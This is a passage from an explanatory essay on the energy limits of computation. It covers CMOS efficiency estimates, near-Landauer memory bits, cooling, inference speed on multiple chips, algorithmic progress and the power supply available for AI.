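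The next table assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak, that the server draws its full rated power, and that cooling and power conversion add another 20%.

| H100, 16-bit | FLOP per joule | Multiple of the median CMOS minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, chip power | 1.4 × 10¹² | 210 |
| 40% of peak, chip power | 5.7 × 10¹¹ | 520 |
| 40% of peak, server power | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 950 |
| 40% of peak, whole facility | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 1,100 |

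Better transistors could close only part of this larger gap. Software that kept the chip busy could narrow it by up to a factor of 2.5, and a more efficient building could narrow it further.

The gap can be even wider when running a trained model. Tkachenko gives 4 joules per token for Llama 65B. Assuming two operations per weight for each token, that is 33 billion FLOP per joule, about 1/9,000 of the median CMOS limit.

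### How the CMOS estimate works

Ho and colleagues did their study for the research group Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, one of the three, had also argued against Cannell's tile model. They add up the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging the wires between them:

E = QM + CLMV².

E is the energy per operation, Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and M is the number of switching events per operation. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switching event, and V is the supply voltage. The model covers 4-bit operations on chips between 0 and 100°C. It excludes optical links, carbon nanotubes, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover their signal energy.

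| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation (M) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.02 to 0.2 picofarads per millimetre |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The number of switches comes from a textbook 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. This multiplier needs 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues reduce to 300, assuming a designer could merge some of them. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch in any cycle, so the low figure is 30.

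Real chips need far more circuitry than a bare multiplier. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the 4,800 or so in a bare 16-bit multiplier. The high figure of 3,000 includes this tenfold overhead and is based on every transistor switching.

Ho and colleagues estimated from the H100's power consumption that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing of neighbouring gates in a recent manufacturing process. They expect this ratio to hold as transistors shrink. In an industry roadmap, the spacing falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the high figure of 190 nanometres of wire. The low figure is based on a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, which comes from estimates of the smallest transistor that could work.

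Wire capacitance hardly changed in the industry's roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. A better insulator could reduce it by a factor of four at most. Thinner or more widely spaced wires would also reduce it, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and wider spacing makes the chip bigger. The tenfold reduction at the low end of the range is therefore very optimistic.

A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, giving each doubling within a range the same chance. It also varied how strongly the quantities were correlated, because nobody knows the true correlation. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. Dividing by 16 gives the equivalent figure for 16-bit arithmetic.

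In their summary, Ho and colleagues say a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement is possible. That range covers about one standard deviation on each side of their central estimate of 207, so their model implies a roughly one in three chance that the true limit lies outside it. The spread also reflects their uncertainty about the inputs. They chose the input ranges partly by judgement, and other experts might choose differently.

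### Where the estimate is weakest

Wire energy depends on the square of the voltage. A transistor can in theory still switch at 36 millivolts, but its on current is then only about four times its off current, too small a difference for complex logic. In studies of real circuits, energy per operation is lowest at around 0.2 volts, and another analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. If the voltage range were 0.5 to 0.6 volts instead of 0.1 to 0.6, the energy at the middle of all the ranges would roughly triple, and the possible improvement would fall from about 200-fold to about 70-fold.

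Low voltages also bring back leakage, which the model leaves out. Older flat transistors leak around 10 nanoamps each, so the 80 billion in an H100 would waste 520 watts if they were of that type. Modern fin-shaped transistors leak about a fifty-thousandth as much, or 0.01 watts for the whole chip, so Ho and colleagues treat leakage as negligible as long as the voltage stays high enough. To keep a transistor fast at a low supply voltage, a designer has to lower the voltage at which it turns on, and each 60-millivolt reduction multiplies leakage by at least ten. A 300-millivolt reduction would multiply it by 100,000, and at a supply of 0.3 volts the 80 billion fin-shaped transistors would waste about 480 watts.

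The number of switches is the largest uncertainty. The estimate spans a factor of 100, and both parts of the energy rise in proportion to the number. The low end may be too low, because the one-in-ten activity rate is an average over a whole chip, and a multiplier in constant use probably switches a larger share of its transistors.

Some of the transistors in the simulation would also be too unreliable to use. The lowest switching energy is about 7 kT, at which a switch errs about once in 1,400 operations by the exponential law. Nearly half the simulated values lie below the 39 kT needed for one error in 10¹⁷. (The paper also gives kT ln 2 as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is really kT, but the ranges are too wide for this to matter.)

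The model counts only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits, so it omits the energy used to fetch data. Ho and colleagues put a read from off-chip memory at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 80 picojoules for a 16-bit number. The median minimum energy for a 16-bit operation is 0.0034 picojoules, so a chip would have to use each fetched number in about 24,000 operations for the arithmetic to take as much energy as the fetch.

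The conversion from 4 bits to 16 assumes that energy rises with the square of the precision, which is true of a simple multiplier but not of whole chips. Compared with 32-bit numbers, GPUs in Epoch AI's data ran on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore made them just over twice as fast, where the square law would predict a factor of 16.

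Most of these problems make the estimate overstate how much CMOS can improve. The median energy for a whole 4-bit operation, 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, is also about the same as the energy of one logic signal at the end of the industry roadmap that Frank and Edwards cite, and an operation takes many signals. A fifty-fold gain therefore looks more plausible than a thousandfold gain for anything that resembles a present chip. The estimate is still useful because Ho and colleagues show every input, so a critic can change one and recalculate the result.

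### How much of the room chipmakers have used

Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI chips in 32-bit arithmetic doubled about every three years between 2010 and 2023. The B200 came two years after the H100 and performs 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, which matches that pace.

If the trend has continued, the best chips at the end of 2026 are about three times as efficient as the H100, and the median limit is about 70 times higher still. Chipmakers would then have completed about a fifth of the doublings in efficiency between the H100 and the median limit. At the same pace, they would reach the 50-fold limit around 2039, the median limit around 2045 and the thousandfold limit in the early 2050s. These dates assume steady progress right up to each limit, which is unlikely because the easiest savings tend to come first.

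New manufacturing processes alone are improving more slowly than that. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that in June IBM announced a process that fits nearly twice as many transistors into a given area as the one it showed in 2021, and is up to 70% more energy efficient. A 70% gain in five years would double efficiency every six and a half years. Chip designers have to get the rest of the improvement from better layouts, specialised circuits and lower precision.

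IBM glues two wafers together to stack one layer of transistors on another. The "0.7-nanometre" in the process's name is a generation label, not a physical dimension; even in the industry's 3-nanometre processes, gates are about 48 nanometres apart. In the model above, doubling the density shortens the average wire by a factor of about 1.4, so most of IBM's saving could come from shorter wires. The company hopes to start production within five years but still has problems with thermal noise and with fitting the chips into existing systems.

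### What the CMOS limit would allow

Ho and colleagues also estimated how large a training run could get before energy limited it. They multiplied 5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly the world's total energy use in 2021, by the median 16-bit efficiency. This gives about 10³⁵ operations in a year, some ten billion times the computing used to train GPT-4.

Changing the efficiency changes the answer enormously.

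| Efficiency assumed | Operations on a year of world energy |
|---|---|
| H100, 40% of peak, whole facility | 1.3 × 10³² |
| H100, peak speed, chip power | 7 × 10³² |
| Median CMOS limit | 1.5 × 10³⁵ |
| Landauer estimate per operation | 10⁴⁰ |

Nobody could devote the world's whole energy supply to one model, and part of that total is fuel energy that power stations lose as waste heat. With 1% of the total, the median limit would still allow about 10³³ operations. Ho and colleagues conclude that, considering energy alone, CMOS could support far larger training runs than today's, but that exceeding 10³⁵ operations would probably require a radical change such as adiabatic computing.

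The limit also sets a minimum cost for computing. In August 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000. If chips became almost free, electricity would be most of the cost. At the same electricity price, a dollar of electricity would buy about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations on an H100 at peak speed and about 10²² at the median limit. Only cheaper power or a different technology could raise the second figure.

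### Magnetic bits

Some individual memory devices come far closer to the Landauer bound than any processor. A magnetic bit stores 0 or 1 as a small magnet's direction. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) describes a test of the bound using such bits. One magnetic field lowered the barrier between the two directions, and another then pushed the magnet towards 1.

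*Altermagnetic spintronics* (2025) reports that magnetic bits have worked at the Landauer bound only with switching times above a microsecond, while commercial magnetic memory switches about a thousand times faster. Commercial devices switch their bits with electric currents, which produce heat many orders of magnitude above the bound. *Energy-efficient picosecond spin-orbit torque magnetization switching in ferro- and ferrimagnetic films* (2024) projects that very short current pulses could switch a magnet 100 nanometres across using 9 fJ, a tenth of what longer pulses need. That is still about three million times the Landauer bound at room temperature.

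Designers gave up on switching bits with magnetic fields because it used a lot of energy and a field is hard to confine to one bit. Badarneh, Cai and Santos (2026), in *Optimal Control Drives Ultrafast and Energy‐Efficient Magnetization Switching*, reconsider it for van der Waals magnets, which are crystals made of weakly bound layers. They use optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system while minimizing a quantity such as energy use, to shape the field pulse, and find that this makes fields competitive with electric currents and, in some conditions, better.

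Using less energy than current-driven switching is a modest standard, because current-driven switching is far from the bound. Theory also sets a minimum switching energy for a magnet that turns as a single unit, which better pulses can approach. For fast switching, this minimum is inversely proportional to the time allowed, much as it is for erasing a bit. For slow switching, it levels off at an amount proportional to the energy barrier between the magnet's two directions and to its internal friction.

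### A superconducting bit at five times the bound

The closest recent result comes from a superconductor. A magnetic field can pass through some superconductors only as vortices, tiny whirlpools of current. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied single vortices in a 55-nanometre-thick niobium film cooled to 4.2 K. Defects in the film hold a vortex in place. Where two defects lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex can sit at either one, so its position can store a bit.

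An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor above the film tracked it to within about 0.3 nanometres. The heat was too small to measure, so Fridman and colleagues calculated the energy loss from how much the vortex lagged behind the force. A vortex that moves exactly in step with the force gives back all the energy it receives, but it lags and loses energy when it gets stuck behind a barrier and then jumps.

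In one pair of sites, a full cycle, which moves the vortex across and back, took as little energy as four times the Landauer bound. An erasure should take about a quarter of the energy of a full cycle, because it moves the vortex across at most once and a random bit is already in the right place half the time.

Some slow cycles used less energy than the bound. They don't break the second law, because in those cycles the vortex hopped between the sites on its own much faster than the current pushed it, so the bit randomised itself within each cycle and stored nothing.

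The headline figure, about five times the bound at 150,000 cycles per second, comes from simulating erasure in one of the measured pairs of sites. The experiment could not perform an erasure directly because it needs a steady alternating current. Fridman and colleagues expect a faster device, running at 250 million cycles per second, to need about ten times the bound.

The simulated bit also lasts only roughly a seventh of a millisecond, or about 20 cycles, because the vortex in that pair of sites hops by itself about 7,000 times a second. Other pairs in the film would keep a bit for days or far longer, but the pair that held its vortex most firmly also lost the most energy per cycle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that moving a bit can take very little energy, but weaker evidence that a useful memory can work at five times the bound.

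### Counting the refrigerator

The bound is 71 times lower at 4.2 K than at 300 K, but the energy used for refrigeration at least cancels this reduction. Suppose a device releases heat E at a low temperature T_c, and a refrigerator uses work W to move that heat into a room at temperature T. The device loses entropy E/T_c and the room gains (E + W)/T. Total entropy cannot fall, so the total energy E + W must be at least E × T/T_c.

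For the vortex bit, T/T_c is 300/4.2, or about 71. The Landauer bound rises by the same factor from 4.2 K to 300 K, so with a perfect refrigerator the bit would still use five times the bound.

| Device | Energy at the device (joules) | Energy with ideal cooling (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer bound at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex bit, 150 kHz, simulated | 2.0 × 10⁻²² | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 |
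| Vortex bit, 250 MHz, projected | 4.0 × 10⁻²² | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10 |
| CMOS logic signal, roadmap minimum | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | No refrigeration | 70,000 |
| Magnetic bit, picosecond pulse, projected | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No refrigeration | 3 million |

Amir reports a claim that the vortex bit has a million-fold advantage over today's chips. Similarly, in the table, the slower vortex bit uses a millionth of the energy of the final CMOS signal before cooling is counted. An ideal refrigerator would cut that advantage to a factor of about 14,000, and one that needed five times as much work would cut it to about 2,800.

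A refrigerator also uses power when the memory is idle, because heat leaks in from the room. If a one-kilowatt refrigerator cooled a single vortex bit running at 150,000 cycles per second, each cycle would use about 7 millijoules, more than 10¹⁸ times the Landauer bound. Vortex bits have an advantage only when very many of them share a refrigerator. Fridman and colleagues suggest using them alongside quantum computers, which need a refrigerator anyway.

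## What an energy ceiling would mean for how fast machines think

A limit on operations per joule limits thinking speed only if a machine cannot get more power or cannot get rid of the heat. *Brain Efficiency* argues that heat is the obstacle. Its author, Cannell, imagines an artificial brain that uses 10 watts at about 1,000 steps a second, roughly neurons' maximum firing rate. At a megahertz it would think 1,000 times as fast and use 10 kilowatts. At a gigahertz it would think a million times as fast and use 10 megawatts, and if it were the size of a real brain, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's. Cannell concludes that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy, and that even a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain with the same clock rate.

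### Getting the heat out

Cannell's temperatures apply only if heat leaves solely by radiating from the surface. Flowing water removes far more heat. Water that warms by 30°C carries away about 125 kilojoules per litre, so the megahertz brain would need about five litres a minute, the flow of a bathroom tap. Engineers already cool machines that produce more heat. A computer from the chipmaker Cerebras, built around a single piece of silicon about 21 centimetres across, draws about 23 kilowatts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

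The gigahertz brain would be much harder to cool. It would need 80 litres of water a second, and if channels filled half of a one-litre cube, the water would have to flow through them at 16 metres a second. Ten megawatts may also be too low an estimate of its power use. Cannell notes that circuits at the brain's voltage could run at megahertz speeds, but gigahertz speeds would need a higher voltage and so more energy per operation.

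A machine can also be larger than a skull, which makes it easier to cool but means signals must travel farther. The brain's fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres in one step, roughly the width of the brain. Signals in a computer travel at about half the speed of light, so they can cross a much larger machine in one step.

| Steps per second | Speed relative to the brain | Power, by Cannell's scaling | Distance a signal covers in one step |
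|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 times | 10 kW | 150 m |
| 100 million | 100,000 times | 1 MW | 1.5 m |
| 1 billion | 1 million times | 10 MW | 15 cm |

The megahertz brain could be as large as a building, but at 100 megahertz the machine would have to fit a megawatt into a cube about 1.5 metres wide. Its heat density would be a little over three times that of a rack of 72 of NVIDIA's liquid-cooled Blackwell GPUs. Cannell's heat limit therefore becomes serious somewhere between 100,000 and a million times the brain's speed, so it would still allow machines that think far faster than people.

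### What an agent costs to run

An AI agent that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, that costs $876, or about $1,050 if cooling and power conversion add a fifth. A person paid $25 an hour for 2,000 hours earns $50,000. An agent that took the same 2,000 hours to do the same work could draw 250 kilowatts before its electricity cost as much as the wage.

As with the H100, the chip costs more than the electricity it uses. A B200, which also draws a kilowatt, sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Over five years, that is around $7,000 a year, eight times the electricity bill. If the price of electricity tripled, the combined cost of the chip and its electricity would rise by less than a quarter.

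Faster thinking doesn't raise the energy bill per thought if the energy per operation stays the same. Cannell's 10-watt brain uses $8.76 of electricity in a year. His 10-megawatt version uses $8.8 million, but it does a million years' worth of thinking in that time, so each year's worth of thinking still costs $8.76.

### Many thinkers or one fast one

Unlike Cannell's imagined brain, real AI chips have most of their memory separate from their arithmetic circuits. He estimates that one GPU from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and together they could do enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies of it.

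Running a thousand copies of a machine increases throughput (the total work done per second) but not serial speed (the rate at which a single chain of thought advances). For example, the copies could read a thousand papers at once but could not finish one long proof a thousand times sooner.

A language model's serial speed is the number of tokens it can write per second for one user. If the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token, the limit on this speed follows in three steps.

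1. A model with N weights of p bytes each occupies pN bytes, and the chip must read all of them to produce one token.
2. If the memory delivers B bytes per second, this takes at least pN/B seconds.
3. The next token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot start it early. The model can write at most B/pN tokens per second.

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so faster arithmetic would not help. Storing the weights in 4 bits would raise the limit to 229 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* applies the same formula to a leading phone and gets a limit of 19 tokens per second for a 4-bit model with 8 billion weights.

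Batching uses the chip's idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users with each reading of the weights. According to a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the B200 could serve about 280 users per reading before the arithmetic took longer than the reading. Total output would rise to 16,000 tokens per second, but each user would still get 57. In practice each user would get somewhat less, because the chip must also read every user's key-value cache.

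A model can write more tokens each time it reads its weights, or read fewer weights for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model guesses four tokens, and the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each one after accepting those before it, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Other models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5 uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion.

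### Splitting a model over many chips

If n chips each hold an equal share of the weights, they can read their shares at the same time, so reading takes 1/n as long. But each chip then has only part of every sum, so several times in each layer the chips must exchange their partial results and add them up before any of them can continue.

Erdil estimates the delay as follows. The most efficient way to divide a large table of weights is along both its rows and its columns, so each exchange involves about √n chips. Arranged in a ring, they pass data round it twice, which takes 2(√n − 1) hops. With L layers, r exchanges per layer and a time h per hop, the time per token is

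T = 2Lrh(√n − 1) + pN/nB.

The delay grows with the number of chips while the reading time shrinks, so there is a best number of chips even if money is no object. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n = (pN/LrhB)^(2/3).

The table applies the formula to the same 70-billion-weight model on B200s, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop.

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
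|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 0 | 57 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 199 |
| 14 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 333 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 210 |
| 256 | 0.07 | 9.6 | 103 |

Beyond 14 chips, adding more makes the model slower. At that point, doubling the memory speed would raise the best speed by a factor of about 1.3, while halving the delay per hop would raise it by a factor of 1.5. Erdil finds that running at the highest possible speed takes about three times as much GPU time per token as the cheapest arrangement. For older H100 chips, the formula gives a maximum of about 240 tokens per second, and the fastest service Erdil found for a model of this size on NVIDIA hardware reached about 150.

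Measurements show the same diminishing returns. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights on NVIDIA's H200 chips. One chip took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight took 1.43, so eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. With eight chips, exchanging data between them took 30% of the time. The chips spent much of each exchange waiting for every chip to signal that it was ready. The group let chips start fetching data before those signals arrived and repeat the exchange if the data was incomplete. Together with two other changes, this made the model 18.6% faster.

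Very little of the delay comes from the speed of light. A signal could travel 150 metres along a wire in the microsecond that Erdil allows per hop, but neighbouring chips may be less than a metre apart. Switches, software and waiting take up nearly all of the microsecond, and engineers can reduce these delays.

*Efficient LLM Inference*, an NVIDIA study by Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), assumes that a complete exchange among as many as 128 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, compared with about 20 under Erdil's formula. At that speed, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights could write about 2,000 tokens per second. Each token would take about 0.14 milliseconds for reading the weights and 0.36 for the exchanges.

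In the same study, 128 chips reach their maximum speed of 2,059 tokens per second when they serve a single user. Slowing by about 7%, to 1,913 tokens per second for each user, lets them serve many users at once and produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per joule.

### The fastest machines of 2026

Cerebras avoids most of the reading delay by keeping weights on the same chip that does the arithmetic. The chip holds 44 gigabytes and can read all of it in about two microseconds. If reading were the only limit, a model that fit on the chip could generate several hundred thousand tokens per second. Actual speeds are around a thousand, so other delays must take up most of the time.

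| Model | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on an NVIDIA B200 | 594 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware | 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware | 981 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas HC1 | 16,960 |

ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives the figures for Llama, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) gives the figure for Kimi, a model with a trillion weights. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee on Codex-Spark.

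People read about four to seven tokens per second, so GPT-5.6 Sol writes more than 100 times as fast as they read. It does not necessarily think 100 times as fast, because a model may write thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, and an agent often has to wait for a program to finish or an experiment to run.

The Taalas HC1 chip is so fast because it never reads its main weights from a separate memory. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the model into the circuit itself, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Davies and colleagues had predicted that going beyond 10,000 tokens per second would take smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. The HC1 runs a small model from 2024 with its weights cut to 3 and 6 bits, so a large model would be a stronger test of that prediction. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which several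 such chips run DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens per second. Changing the model means making new chips, which takes about two months.

The HC1's high speed did not require much energy per token. A server holding several HC1 cards draws about 2.5 kilowatts. Even if the whole server generated only one stream of 17,000 tokens per second, it would use 0.15 joules per token. Tkachenko's figure for GPUs is 4 joules per token, for a model eight times as large. Per weight, the Taalas server would use less than a third as much energy, because fixed weights do not have to be fetched, which saves both time and energy.

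### Fewer operations for the same answer

Physical laws set a minimum energy for some operations, such as erasing a bit, but not for reaching a conclusion, because a better algorithm can reach the same conclusion with fewer operations.

For example, a Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Calculating it directly for N samples takes about N² operations, or 10¹² for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N, or 20 million. At the same energy per operation, a computer could therefore do 50,000 times as many transforms per joule.

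For six decades N log N remained the standard, and nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) operations are enough, and that no method can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains why this will save little energy in practice. For a million samples, the factor multiplying N falls from about 20 to about 4.5, so the count is at most four or five times smaller. The proof also counts only arithmetic, not the work of moving data, which takes up most of the time in real programs, and it allows methods that need impractically precise numbers.

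Some computations now have a proven minimum number of operations. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, the main work in training a neural network, takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. On the same day as the Fourier result, OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving a minimum above n² to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

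The minimum still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) puts it at n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions when the tables are n by n and n is at least 2. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion by the ordinary method, and no practical method comes near the minimum. The theorem also covers only the exact product of two tables. A different model might answer the same question with smaller tables or fewer tokens, and the theorem doesn't limit how far either could be reduced.

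### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. Estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year across several studies. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply a slower pace of about 1.9-fold a year, based on gains from data and model design that multiply to a factor of 44 over six years.

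Even a factor of 1.9 a year is faster than the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI chips, which has been a factor of about 1.26 a year. Over six years, chips at that rate become four times as efficient, while the algorithms in Patel and Han's experiments became 44 times as efficient.

Model size explains some of the disagreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in that time. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, it finds that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, less than the hardware. It also attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. Because the past rate depends so heavily on one invention, it is a poor guide to the next ten years.

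These figures are for training. They apply to the energy used per answer only when a better method produces an equally capable model that is smaller or needs fewer tokens. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 does not establish the rate either, because the record that Cotra and Denain analysed combines the effects of better algorithms and more computing.

### When energy would become the limit

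Electricity can be scarce even when it is cheap. In 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the supply of power to data centres, rather than budget or floor space, was limiting OpenAI, so the company designed its own chip to produce as many tokens as possible per megawatt. A company in that position would pay more for electricity, but it has to wait for power stations and grid connections.

A fixed power supply limits the total amount of machine thinking. OpenAI has agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. If each token took 2 joules, that would produce 375 million tokens per second, enough for 375,000 streams of 1,000 tokens per second each. If top speed took 30 times as much energy per token, as in the NVIDIA study, only 12,500 streams could run, each still at 1,000 tokens per second.

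Longer answers could use up the supply quickly. If a billion people each asked 20 questions a day and got 500-token answers at 2 joules per token, the average power would be about 230 megawatts. If a reasoning model wrote 50,000 tokens for each answer, the same questions would take 23 gigawatts, about 30 times the power covered by OpenAI's deal with Cerebras. Running every question several times and taking a vote would multiply the power by the number of runs.

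A stall in chip efficiency would mean that every token not eliminated by better algorithms needed more energy than it would have if chips had kept improving. For training, the stall would matter less than the growth in demand. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the computing for a 100-megawatt training run grew at that rate, the run would need 100 gigawatts after about five years with chips improving at their usual pace, and only about nine months sooner if chips stopped improving.

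The world used energy at an average rate of about 19 terawatts in 2021. One per cent of that, 190 gigawatts, could power 190 million agents at a kilowatt each. Running billions of them would require much more power, more efficient chips or models that do the same work with fewer operations.
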